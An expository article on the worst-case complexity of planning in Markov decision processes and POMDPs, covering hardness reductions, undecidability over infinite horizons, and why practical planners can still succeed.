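# Worst-Case Hardness of Sequential Planning and the Practical Success of AI Agents

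## Planning problems and what a hardness theorem says

Sequential planning is the problem of choosing a series of actions when each action affects what the later ones can achieve. A warehouse robot choosing a route and a chess program choosing a move are both planning. Since the 1980s computer scientists have studied how much time and memory a computer needs to find the best plan, and most of their results are discouraging. They have proved that some versions of the problem have no fast algorithm that handles every case, and that others could have one only if a widely held conjecture were false. A few versions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly on every case, however long it runs.

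Programs nevertheless plan well in many demanding settings. The same gap between theory and practice exists elsewhere in computing. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes that current tools often solve, or nearly solve, practical cases of problems such as finding a travelling salesman's route. Textbooks once treated the hardness of those problems as a reason to give up. These successes are consistent with the theory, but explaining why requires stating exactly what the planning problems are and what a proof of hardness covers.

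### Markov decision processes

The basic model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and two tables. For each state and action, one table lists the probability of each possible next state, and the other lists the reward. The agent always knows which state it is in, and the probabilities depend only on that state and the chosen action.

A solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, use the example of building a sand castle to show why a policy can beat a fixed list of actions. Digging a moat works with probability 1/2. Building the castle works with probability 1/2 behind a moat and 1/4 without one. A fixed list that digs twice and then builds produces a castle with probability 0.4375. A policy that digs until a moat appears,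 giving up after three tries, and then builds raises the probability to 0.469, and it digs 1.75 times on average instead of twice.

The horizon is the number of steps over which a plan is judged. If it is infinite, total reward could grow without limit, so theorists usually multiply each reward by a discount factor γ below 1, once for every earlier step. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step counts as 10 × 0.9² = 8.1.

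Richard Bellman's value iteration, an algorithm from the 1950s, finds the best policy by working backwards from the end. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, write its central equation as

vₙ(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · vₙ₋₁(s′) ], with v₀(s) = 0.

Here vₙ(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from state s with n steps left. It equals the reward R for the best action now, plus the discounted average value of the possible next states s′ after that action. The algorithm computes the values for one step left, then two, and so on up to the horizon.

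### When the agent cannot see its state

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent's observations give it only incomplete information about the state. Suppose a delivery robot restarts and does not know whether it is in the east corridor or the west one. In the east corridor, its charger is behind the left door and a stairwell is behind the right door. In the west corridor, the two are reversed. Reaching the charger gives a reward of 10, and falling down the stairwell gives a reward of −20. The robot can also stay put, for a reward of 0, or take a camera reading, for a reward of −1. The problem would be trivial if the robot knew which corridor it was in.

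What the robot has instead is a belief: the probability it assigns to each state, given everything it has done and seen. Say it starts at 0.5 for each corridor, and the camera reports a window with probability 0.8 in the east corridor and 0.3 in the west. The robot takes a reading and gets a window. To update, it multiplies each old probability by the chance of that report, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for east and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for west. It then divides both by their sum, 0.55. The new belief is 0.73 east and 0.27 west. (Had the robot also moved, it would first have used the transition table to work out where it might have ended up.)

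Before the reading, the left door had an expected reward of 10 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5 = −5. Its expected reward is now about 1.8, but the robot should take another reading before choosing a door. A second window report, which has a probability of 0.66, would raise the belief in east to 0.88 and the left door's expected reward to 6.3. If no window appears, the robot can stay where it is. Another reading therefore has an expected value of at least 0.66 × 6.3 − 1, or about 3.2, even though it earns nothing by itself and only improves the belief. A POMDP policy has to weigh such actions and assign an action to every belief that might arise, whereas the fully informed robot needed an action for only two states.

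### Planning and learning

So far the agent has had the tables from the start, as a chess program does because it knows the rules. A robot in an unmapped building has to discover the probabilities and rewards by acting. The natural measure of difficulty is then sample complexity, the number of interactions with the environment a learner needs to find a near-optimal policy. A policy is near-optimal if its expected reward is within a stated amount of the best possible.

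The amount of computation a task requires is separate from the amount of interaction it requires. A robot looking for a charger behind one of a thousand unmarked doors may have to open nearly all of them, even with unlimited computing power. In chess, a player who knows all the rules may still need a lot of computation to find the best move.

### Complexity classes and reductions

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the time or memory they need grows with the size of the input. Theorists mostly work with yes/no questions, such as whether an MDP has a policy with an expected reward above 7. An instance is one MDP with one threshold, and the problem is the infinite collection of all such instances.

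An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the problems that have such algorithms, and theorists call these problems "tractable". NP contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. For example, a completed grid shows that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution. The table lists P, NP and three larger classes, each of which contains all the classes above it.

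| Class | What an algorithm may use | A planning problem complete for the class | Proved to differ from P? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Polynomial time | MDP with every state listed | – |
| NP | Polynomial time to check a proposed solution | Best fixed list of actions in such an MDP | No |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, any amount of time | POMDP with a short horizon | No |
| EXP | Exponential time | MDP described by yes/no variables | Yes |
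| NEXP | Exponential time to check a proposed solution | Decentralized POMDP (several agents with a common reward, each acting on its own observations) with a short horizon | Yes |

"Complete" is defined using reductions. A reduction translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If the translation is fast, a fast algorithm for the second problem gives a fast algorithm for the first. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it. It is complete if it also belongs to the class, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the class.

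Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk give a short reduction to planning from satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a formula made of clauses, such as (x or y) and (not x or y), has some choice of true and false for its variables that makes every clause true. The reduction turns the formula into an MDP where the agent must commit to its whole list of actions in advance. The first step draws one clause at random. Each later action sets one variable to true or false, and the agent reaches the goal if its choices make the drawn clause true.

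In the example, setting both variables to true satisfies both clauses, so that list of actions always reaches the goal. Setting x to true and y to false fails whenever the draw produces (not x or y), so it succeeds half the time. In general, a list always succeeds exactly when its assignment satisfies the whole formula. With m clauses, any other list succeeds with probability at most 1 − 1/m. A fast method for finding the best list would therefore solve satisfiability fast, and with it every problem in NP. The problem is hard only because the agent must choose its actions without seeing which clause was drawn. An agent that could see the clause would only have to satisfy that one, which is easy.

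Whether completeness proves a problem intractable depends on the class. Theorists have proved that P differs from EXP, and hence from NEXP, so a problem complete for either class has no polynomial-time algorithm. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP or PSPACE. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997) therefore call some planning problems provably intractable and those complete for NP or PSPACE only probably intractable, in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*.

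Most computer scientists believe that P differs from NP (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). AI has recently changed the evidence around this conjecture without settling it. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger conjecture that satisfiability takes time exponential in the number of variables. In November, both companies proved that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P differs from NP. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to 95% after the October result, then raised it to 96% after the November one (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). A proof that P differs from NP would also separate P from PSPACE, because PSPACE contains NP.

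### Why fully observed planning is easy on paper

MDPs themselves are tractable. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding an optimal policy is P-complete, which means that it takes polynomial time but most likely can't be sped up dramatically by using many processors in parallel. One suitable algorithm is linear programming, a general method for optimizing a quantity subject to linear constraints. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, explain that this takes time polynomial in the number of states, actions and digits in the tables.

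For finite horizons, this holds only if the number of steps is not vastly larger than the description of the MDP. Twenty binary digits can encode a horizon of a million steps. Balaji and colleagues proved that when the input gives the horizon in binary, deciding whether a particular first action is optimal is EXP-complete.

A much bigger limitation is that the running time is polynomial in the number of states. People usually describe a planning problem by its variables, such as whether each door is open or each parcel has arrived, and rarely list its states. Fifty yes/no variables give 2⁵⁰ states, or about 10¹⁵. A computer that updates a billion states per second would need 13 days for a single pass of value iteration. With 80 variables, one pass would take about 38 million years.

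*On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2004) concludes that MDPs look easy only because an explicit listing inflates the input, and running time is judged relative to input size. This is true for any domain with many variables. In the paper's example, ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin, take a few lines to describe, but the explicit table needs 10 × 2²⁰ probabilities, more than ten million. When the input is instead a compact description, which gives the variables and rules for how actions change them, solving an MDP is EXP-complete, or PSPACE-complete if the plan may take only polynomially many steps. Planning can therefore be intractable even when the agent observes the full state.

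### The qualifiers in a hardness theorem

A typical theorem of this kind is that, unless P equals PSPACE, no single algorithm is guaranteed to answer every instance correctly in time polynomial in the instance's size, as that size grows without limit. A program can fail to meet any of these conditions and still work in practice.

Worst-case hardness concerns whether an algorithm is fast on every instance, so one family of hard instances is enough to prove it. Reductions tend to produce strange instances, such as MDPs that encode logical formulas. Linear programming shows how little such families may matter in practice. The simplex method takes exponentially many steps on examples that Klee and Minty constructed in 1972. Yet Littman, Dean and Kaelbling report that practitioners used it because the algorithms with a polynomial guarantee were far too slow in practice. This is encouraging, but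 it is not a general rule. They also cite experiments on MDPs in which many easy problems were mixed with extraordinarily hard ones, so the difficulty in practice depends heavily on which instances turn up.

The growing size matters because complexity classes describe how the time or memory needed grows with problem size, and they place no limit on any single problem of fixed size. An exponential algorithm may be usable on 20 yes/no variables, which give only about a million states. An algorithm with a better growth rate can also be useless at practical sizes. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Anthropic's new algorithm for satisfiability overtakes brute force only when a formula has more than 10^10000 variables. Basu and Sabin similarly caution that even a proof that P equals NP might not supply a method fast enough to use.

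The theorems usually concern algorithms that guarantee the optimal policy, or a correct answer about whether any policy exceeds a given reward, which is a demanding standard. A robot that takes two camera readings and then picks the likelier door may do nearly as well as the best policy, even if no one can prove it. However, accepting an approximate answer does not always make the problem easier, since some hardness results also cover algorithms that guarantee a reward within a fixed distance of the best.

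The theorem concerns a single algorithm that accepts any instance. An engineer with one warehouse to run can build a program for that warehouse alone and spend months of computing time on it before the warehouse opens. This preparation is limited because the result has to fit in memory. Liberatore proved that some compactly described MDPs have no optimal policy small enough to store, even when the policy can be written as a program, so no amount of advance computation can produce one. His proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of classes between NP and PSPACE, does not collapse, which most theorists believe.

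## Why hidden information makes finite-horizon planning hard

A POMDP can be very hard to solve even with a modest number of states and a short horizon. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that deciding whether such a POMDP has a policy with at least a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete. In the previous section's satisfiability reduction, an agent had to choose values for a formula's variables without knowing which clause would count. This proof uses the same idea and adds coin flips that the agent can see and react to.

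### The reduction from quantified formulas

A quantified formula puts "there is" or "for every" in front of each variable. Take this one:

There is an x such that, for every y, there is a z such that (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z).

The formula is true because setting x to true satisfies the first clause, and setting z to the opposite of y satisfies the other two. This choice of z is possible since z comes after y and may depend on it. If z had to come before y, the formula would be false, because whichever value z takes, one value of y makes the second or third clause false.

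Deciding whether a quantified formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) describes it as a game. One player sets the "there is" variables and tries to make all the clauses true, while an opponent sets the "for every" variables. The formula is true exactly when the first player has a winning strategy.

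The reduction turns this game into a POMDP by replacing the opponent with coin flips. For the example, it works like this:

1. A random draw picks one of the three clauses, each with probability 1/3. The agent does not see which.
2. The agent sets x.
3. A coin flip sets y, and the agent sees the result.
4. The agent sets z.
5. If the drawn clause is false, the agent gets a reward of −1. Otherwise it gets 0.

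An agent that sets x to true and z to the opposite of y always makes all three clauses true, so its expected reward is 0. Swapping steps 3 and 4 gives the false formula. Setting z to true then makes the third clause fail whenever y comes up true, and setting z to false makes the second clause fail whenever y comes up false. Either way, some clause is false with probability 1/2 and is the one drawn with probability 1/3, so the best possible expected reward is −1/6. A planner that can tell 0 from −1/6 can therefore tell the true formula from the false one.

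As in the satisfiability reduction, the draw has to be hidden. If the agent could see which clause was drawn in the swapped version, it would set x to true for the first clause, z to true for the second and z to false for the third. It would never lose, even though the formula is false.

Coin flips can replace a perfect opponent here, even though they are random, because the question is whether the agent can reach an expected reward of exactly 0. Every sequence of flips has some chance of occurring, so the agent needs a good reply to all of them.

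The translation is fast because the POMDP stays small. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) gives a version with 3mn + 2 states and 2n + 1 steps for a formula with n variables and m clauses. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, that is about 120,000 states and 201 steps. Value iteration would easily solve an MDP of that size. But in the POMDP, if coin flips set half of the variables, the agent may see any of 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) sequences of flips, and the best action can be different after each one.

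### Why polynomial memory is enough

The reduction proves hardness. Completeness also requires an algorithm that uses only polynomial memory, such as a depth-first search. Starting from the current belief, the algorithm tries the first action. For each possible observation, it updates the belief and uses the same procedure to compute the new belief's value with one fewer step left. It averages these values, adds the immediate reward, stores the total and erases everything else. Then it tries the next action and keeps the better total. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of search for a more general problem and also proves that the numbers it handles have only polynomially many digits.

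At any moment the algorithm stores little more than one belief for each step of the branch it is on. With two actions, two observations and a horizon of 50, it stores about 50 beliefs. But there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, branches, and a computer checking a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion years.

The argument assumes that the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the input. If the horizon is written in binary, the search can become too deep for this argument to work, and Brice and colleagues know of no result that settles the problem's complexity in that case.

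The best expected reward can be computed in polynomial memory, but storing the policy that achieves it may require a separate action for every sequence of observations. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that even after unlimited advance computation, a controller with polynomial memory and polynomial time for its decisions probably can't carry out an optimal policy on every instance.

### The gap between true and false formulas

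The agent's best expected reward is 0 when the formula is true and at most −2⁻ᵏ/m when it is false, where k is the number of variables set by coins and m is the number of clauses. If the formula is false, then under any policy at least one sequence of coin flips, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ, leaves it false. At least one clause is then false, so the probability of drawing a false clause is at least 1/m. In the example, k = 1 and m = 3, which gives the −1/6 found above.

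The gap can be this small. Suppose coin flips set the variables y₁ through yₖ, one clause is (y₁ or y₂ or … or yₖ), and the agent can always satisfy the other clauses. The formula is false because every coin might come up false, but with 20 coins and 50 clauses, the agent loses only about once in 52 million attempts.

A planner that guarantees a reward within 0.01 of the best possible could give the same answer for this formula as for a true one, so this reduction alone does not rule out fast near-optimal planning. Brice and colleagues use it to prove that approximate planning is PSPACE-hard, but only for an error of about 2⁻ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially as the formula grows. A crude policy does well on many of these instances. If every clause has three different variables, an agent that sets its own variables by flipping coins satisfies the drawn clause with probability 7/8, so its expected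 reward is within 1/8 of the maximum.

The problem is PSPACE-hard partly because a short input can require very high precision. A threshold that separates 0 from one loss in 52 million can be written in only a few dozen binary digits. Ruling out near-optimal planning requires a different reduction with a much wider gap, which Lusena and colleagues supply.

### What the hard instances look like

POMDPs built from formulas combine several features that rarely occur together. The hidden clause never changes, and no observation gives any information about it, so the agent still assigns each clause probability 1/m just before the end. The delivery robot in the previous section could give up 1 unit of reward for another camera reading, but this agent has no action that tests which clause is hidden. It also can't undo a choice, and the right value for its last variable may depend on a coin flip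 from a hundred steps earlier.

Real tasks often share the first feature. Brice and colleagues mention a robot whose actuators follow one of several possible models, and they test their methods on a benchmark where the agent must identify something as friend or foe. In such tasks the hidden fact stays the same throughout, but evidence about it tends to accumulate. For example, a robot that tries to turn left but drifts right gains evidence about which model its actuators follow. A space probe would match the formula more closely if it had to commit to a long series of irreversible settings with no signal to show which of hundreds of possible faults it had.

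A more familiar example is solitaire Mah-Jongg, in which the player removes matching pairs of tiles and some tiles lie hidden under others. Removals are final, so a bad early choice can make the game impossible to win. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues proved in *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions* that even a rough estimate of the best chance of winning is PSPACE-hard to compute. Their theorem covers games with any number of tiles in any starting arrangement, so it does not show that the layouts people play are hard.

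Exact planning is slow on ordinary benchmarks too. Brice and colleagues ran their solver on robot navigation, rock sampling and identification problems, each in a version with several possible starting states. On one navigation problem with 48 states, the solver took 0.02 seconds for a horizon of two steps and 914 seconds for a horizon of six. The longest horizon it solved on any problem was seven steps, with a limit of one hour per run. These times show how one exact method scales. Another method might scale better, particularly if it did not have to find the exact optimum.

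### Restrictions on the problem

Some restrictions make finite-horizon planning easier in theory, though few make it solvable in polynomial time. The table gives the complexity for several types of POMDP, mostly as Bovy and colleagues report it. The last column is for an agent that faces one of several possible environments and must do well in the worst of them.

| Type of problem | One known environment | Worst of several environments |
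|---|---|---|
| Agent always sees the state (MDP) | In P | PSPACE-complete |
| Agent sees nothing (blind) | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Deterministic transitions and observations | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Agent sometimes sees the state and otherwise sees nothing | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Agent sometimes sees the state and otherwise gets an ordinary observation | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
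| No restriction | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

In the NP-complete cases, there is always an optimal policy short enough to write down, so an algorithm can guess the policy and check its expected reward in polynomial time. A blind agent's policy is a list of actions. With deterministic dynamics, only the starting state is uncertain, and each starting state leads to a single sequence of observations under a given policy. A problem with 100 states therefore has at most 100 sequences to plan for. In the formula game, making the dynamics deterministic removes the coin flips and leaves ordinary satisfiability.

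An agent that sometimes sees the exact state and otherwise sees nothing can forget everything that happened before the last sighting. Its policy only needs to depend on the last state it saw, when it saw it and the current time. For 100 states and 50 steps, a table of this policy has fewer than 250,000 entries. This holds even if the chance of a sighting varies between states.

If ordinary, ambiguous observations replace those blanks, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete again. The extra observations can only help the agent, but they also multiply the number of histories that an optimal policy might have to tell apart. The complexity class measures the work of finding the best policy, and that work can grow even as the best policy improves.

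Bovy and colleagues call this case a revealing POMDP, and their proof also shows that the result implies little about performance. In their version of the formula game, the agent sees the full state, including the clause, with probability 1/2 at each step. Over H steps, the agent still has a 2⁻ᴴ chance of never seeing the clause. To get an expected reward of exactly 0, it must play perfectly even then, so the problem is as hard as before. However, the guaranteed gap between true and false formulas is multiplied by another factor of 2⁻ᴴ. For a formula with 40 variables, 20 of them set by coins, and 50 clauses, the gap falls from about 2 × 10⁻⁸ to about 8 × 10⁻³³. In practice, the agent would usually see the clause within the first few steps and could then concentrate on making that one clause true.

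Other restrictions make approximation easier. Lusena and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko for problems where the reward is the probability of reaching a goal. If no observation is compatible with more than some fixed number of states, a polynomial-time algorithm can get within a fixed distance of the best value. The formula game does not meet this condition, because each of its observations is compatible with at least one state for every clause. Near-optimal planning is also much faster under certain conditions on how informative the observations are.

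### Restrictions on the policy

A designer can also keep the problem unchanged and accept the best policy of a simpler kind, which may do worse than the best unrestricted policy. Bovy and colleagues show that finding the best policy with a limited number of memory states is NP-complete if the limit is polynomial in the size of the problem. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* covers the broader case of any policy with a short description. Even calculating the expected reward of a given policy of this kind is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE, and finding the best one is complete for the class NP^PP.

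### Several possible environments

The last column of the table covers multi-environment POMDPs, in which the agent knows the possible environments but not their probabilities, and one environment applies throughout. A policy is judged by its expected reward in the worst environment. Random choices can help. If a door opens to the left in one environment and to the right in another, an agent that always pushes left fails in the second, while one that flips a coin succeeds half the time in both. Brice and colleagues proved that for n environments, choosing at random among n deterministic policies is enough. This is why the general problem is still in PSPACE.

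MDPs change the most, going from P to PSPACE-complete. Bovy and colleagues show that this happens even if the environments differ only in how they label the states. Their proof uses the formula game again. Label 1 marks the states of the first clause in one environment, those of the second clause in another, and so on. The agent sees a unique label for every state, but it doesn't know which environment it is in, so the clause is hidden just as effectively as it was by missing observations.

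This increase does not occur in blind or deterministic problems. A random choice among blind environments is itself a blind environment with more states, so an optimal policy is still a list of actions. The same reasoning works for deterministic environments. It fails for MDPs, because when an MDP is chosen at random and the agent isn't told which one, the result is a POMDP.

An even stronger adversary could choose new transition probabilities at every step, within given limits. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) shows that finite-horizon planning against such an adversary is PSPACE-hard but decidable, for expected reward and for three other objectives that account for risk.

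## Undecidability and the limits of approximation over unbounded horizons

With a fixed number of steps, a POMDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so an algorithm with enough time can compare them all. That approach fails when a task has no last step, such as a robot's search for its charger with no time limit. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis left the complexity of this case open in 1987. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that the problem is undecidable, a result they first published in 1999. No algorithm can correctly answer, for every POMDP and every threshold, whether some policy has an expected reward above the threshold.

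### Probabilistic finite automata

The proof relies on probabilistic finite automata, which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963. Such an automaton has a finite set of states and reads a string one letter at a time. Each letter has a table of probabilities for moving from one state to another. Some states are accepting, and a string's acceptance probability is the chance that the automaton ends in one of them.

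The sand-castle problem fits this description. Its letters are "dig" and "build", its accepting state is a finished castle, and the string "dig, dig, build" has an acceptance probability of 0.4375.

The emptiness problem is to decide whether a probabilistic finite automaton accepts any string, of any length, with probability above a given threshold, such as 1/2. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) presents three proofs that no algorithm can decide this for every automaton. The oldest, by Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda, dates from 1969.

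A probabilistic automaton becomes a POMDP if its letters are treated as actions and every state produces the same observation, so that the agent never learns anything about its state. Fijalkow (2017) points out in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* that a policy for such a blind agent is just a string of letters. An added action, "stop", leads to the goal from accepting states and to a dead end from all others. A plan that ends with "stop" then succeeds with exactly the string's acceptance probability. No algorithm can decide whether some plan succeeds with probability above 1/2, because it would also solve the emptiness problem, which is undecidable.

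### From halting programs to plans

In 1989, Anne Condon and Richard Lipton found the proof that Madani and colleagues build on. It starts from two-counter machines, which are programs whose only data are two whole numbers, called counters. At each step, the machine can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it or check whether it is zero. These machines can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, so no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary one ever halts.

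The reduction turns a machine into an automaton that accepts some string with high probability exactly when the machine halts. The string has to be a transcript of the machine's run, with each counter value written as a row of symbols. The automaton can easily check whether the transcript has the right format and follows the machine's instructions. But its memory is finite, so it can't count arbitrarily high. If the machine leaves a counter unchanged, for instance, the automaton can't directly check that two very long rows are equal.

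The automaton compares two rows by flipping coins, as Rote explains. It flips a red coin twice for each symbol in the first row and an orange coin twice for each symbol in the second. It also flips a blue coin and a green coin once for each symbol in either row. The result is "different" if red or orange comes up heads every time and neither blue nor green does. It is "same" if blue or green comes up heads every time and neither red nor orange does. Otherwise the comparison is inconclusive, which is by far the most common outcome.

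If the rows are equally long, all four coins get the same number of flips, so "same" and "different" are equally likely. If the rows have 4 and 16 symbols, the red coin gets only 8 flips, so it comes up all heads with probability 1/256. The blue and green coins get 20 flips each, and the chance that either comes up all heads is about 1 in 524,000. "Different" is therefore about 2,000 times as likely as "same". The automaton also tracks the difference in length modulo 12, so it always detects a difference smaller than 12.

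The automaton compares all successive counter values in this way. It judges a transcript correct if every comparison gives "same", and incorrect if every comparison gives "different". The two verdicts are equally likely for a true transcript, but "incorrect" is at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct" for a false one.

Since most readings produce no verdict, the string must repeat the transcript a huge number of times. The automaton accepts at the first "correct" verdict and rejects after ten "incorrect" ones. If the machine halts, enough copies of the true transcript give an acceptance probability above 0.99, because the probability of ten "incorrect" verdicts in a row is about 1 in 1,000. If the machine never halts, every transcript is false, and no string has an acceptance probability above 0.01.

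A planner that could tell whether the best chance of success is 0.99 or 0.01 could therefore decide whether any program halts. This gap is almost as wide as possible, so the result rules out even a rough estimate of that chance. The gap in the previous section's formula games could shrink exponentially, so those games did not rule out near-optimal planning. Lipton (2009), in *The Unbounded Power Of Randomness*, remarks that randomness turns a weak model of computation into one that can compute anything.

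Fijalkow gives another way to get a wide gap. The construction starts with an automaton that accepts a given string with probability x, and builds a new automaton that works in rounds. In each round, the new automaton flips a hidden coin to choose the winning or the losing side, then runs the old automaton on the string n times. The round counts if the coin chose the winning side and all n runs accept, or if it chose the losing side and none do. Otherwise a new round begins.

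The odds of a win are (x/(1 − x))ⁿ to 1. With x = 0.51 and n = 200, that is about 3,000 to 1. If the old automaton accepts some string with probability x above 1/2, the chance of winning can therefore be made arbitrarily close to 1 by increasing n. If it accepts no such string, a win is never more likely than a loss, so the chance of winning is at most 1/2.

In the example with x = 0.51, longer strings bring the chance of winning arbitrarily close to 1, but it never equals 1. An algorithm can decide whether some policy reaches a goal with probability exactly 1, but no algorithm can decide whether policies can get arbitrarily close to 1.

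Undecidability arises even in small POMDPs. Rote constructed a single automaton with 11 states and 53 letters for which the emptiness problem is undecidable when only the starting-state probabilities vary. The difficulty comes from allowing plans of unlimited length.

### Reward criteria and the effect of discounting

Madani and colleagues extended the result to several ways of scoring an infinite run. It covers average reward, for example, because the goal state can give a reward of 1 at every step forever, which makes the long-run average equal the probability of reaching the goal.

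| What the agent maximizes | Can an algorithm decide whether a policy beats a threshold? | Can an algorithm approximate the best value? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching a goal | No | No |
| Total reward without discounting | No | No |
| Average reward per step | No | No |
| Probability of never entering a bad state | No | Yes |
| Discounted total reward | No | Yes |

The table's fourth row reflects a 2025 result cited in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). The last row matters more in practice, because most applications in robotics, health care and dialogue systems use discounted rewards or a finite horizon.

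Discounting makes approximation possible because it limits how much the distant future can matter. If every reward is between 0 and 1, all the rewards after step N together add at most

γᴺ + γᴺ⁺¹ + γᴺ⁺² + … = γᴺ / (1 − γ).

A planner that ignores everything after step N loses no more than this. To keep the loss below ε, it needs

N ≥ ln(1 / (ε(1 − γ))) / ln(1/γ).

With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is ln 200 / ln(1/0.95), or about 103.3, so 104 steps are enough. The largest possible total reward is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so an error of 0.1 is small by comparison.

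The exact threshold question is still undecidable. A program could compute the best value more and more precisely until the threshold fell outside the margin of error. It would eventually stop unless the best value equalled the threshold. No general method can rule out such a tie in advance. For an engineer, a policy that ties with the threshold is usually about as good as one that barely exceeds it.

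Cutting off the horizon leaves a finite-horizon POMDP, which can still be far too large to solve exactly. With two actions and two observations, there are 4¹⁰⁴ possible histories after 104 steps, or about 4 × 10⁶².

Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 increases the number of steps required only from 104 to 149. Moving the discount factor closer to 1 adds far more steps. For an error of 0.1, γ = 0.99 requires 688 steps and γ = 0.999 requires 9,206.

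This growth connects the discounted problem to the undecidable one. Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026) note in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* that, as γ approaches 1, the best discounted reward multiplied by 1 − γ approaches the best long-run average reward. An algorithm can approximate the discounted value for any particular γ, but no algorithm can determine for every POMDP how close to 1 γ must be for the scaled discounted value to be a good estimate of the average.

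### Guarantees that fast algorithms cannot give

Over finite horizons, even near-optimal planning is hard. Lusena and colleagues prove this for algorithms that guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible reward. Their theorems cover every fraction, so guaranteeing 1% of that reward is as hard as guaranteeing 99%.

One proof uses the satisfiability game from the first section, in which the agent sets variables without seeing which clause counts. The proof chains m² copies of the game for a formula with m clauses and rewards the agent only if it wins every copy. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the agent can win them all. If not, its chance of winning them all is at most (1 − 1/m)^(m²), which is less than e⁻ᵐ. For an unsatisfiable formula with 50 clauses, the agent has at most a 98% chance of winning one game and about a 10⁻²² chance of winning all 2,500. An agent that sets the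 variables at random satisfies a clause with three different variables 7/8 of the time, so its chance of winning all 2,500 games is about 10⁻¹⁴⁵.

Chaining is not enough for the quantified formulas that make general POMDPs PSPACE-hard, because their gap can be so small that widening it would take exponentially many copies. Lusena and colleagues instead use a 1992 theorem by Adi Shamir. It implies that every problem in PSPACE translates into formula games in which coin flips replace the opponent and the agent can win either almost always or almost never.

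The POMDP has to check the whole formula, but it has too few states to store the values of all the variables. The agent must therefore repeat a variable's value each time a clause contains it, and it could cheat by changing the value. To deter this, the hidden state records one variable chosen at random, and an agent that changes that variable's value gets no further rewards. With n variables, cheating can add at most 2n to the total reward over any number of games, so the gain becomes negligible when the game is repeated enough times.

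The table lists the main theorems. Under the assumption in the last column, none of the policies can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best reward for policies of the same type.

| Horizon and reward | What the policy may depend on | What the theorem rules out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Current observation | Polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP |
| Finite | Current observation and step number | Polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP |
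| Finite | Whole history | Polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Infinite, discounted or average | Current observation | Polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP |
| Infinite, average | Step number or whole history | Any algorithm | None |

Lusena and colleagues also show that, for policies that depend only on the current observation, no fast algorithm can guarantee even average quality unless P equals NP. In their hard instances, only the optimal policies reach the average.

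For fully observed MDPs with a compact description, guaranteeing a reward within a fixed distance of the best is EXP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it, and this doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. The proof uses rewards with exponentially many digits, so a fixed distance of, say, 10 is an extremely strict standard. The theorem doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that gets within 1% of the best reward.

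Lusena and colleagues still expect existing algorithms to be both fast and close to optimal on many POMDPs. They advise developers to stop looking for one algorithm that guarantees both speed and quality, and they think experiments are perhaps the best way to judge an approximation method.

### Limits on memory

Strictly limiting the agent's memory removes the undecidability. If the policy can depend only on the current observation, deciding whether any such policy earns a positive reward over an infinite horizon is NP-complete. For any fixed amount of memory, deciding whether the agent can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1 is also NP-complete, according to *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024).

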